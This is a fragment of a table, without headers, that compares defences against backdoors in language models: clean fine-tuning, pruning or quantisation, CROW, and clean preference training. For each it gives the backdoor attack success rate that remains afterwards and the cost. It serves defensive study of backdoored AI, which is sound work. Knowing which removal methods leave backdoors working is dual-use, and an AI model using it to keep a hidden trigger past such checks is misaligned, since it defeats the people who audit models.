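| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | Language models: average success of 10% to 78% afterwards | Small | |
| Pruning or quantisation | Language models: average success of 15% to 83% afterwards | Little computation; some loss of answer quality | |
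| CROW | Language models: average success of 0.5% to 7% afterwards | Under four minutes; lower answer quality than clean fine-tuning | |
| Clean preference training | Language models: from over 90% to nearly zero | A further training stage with trustworthy preference data | |
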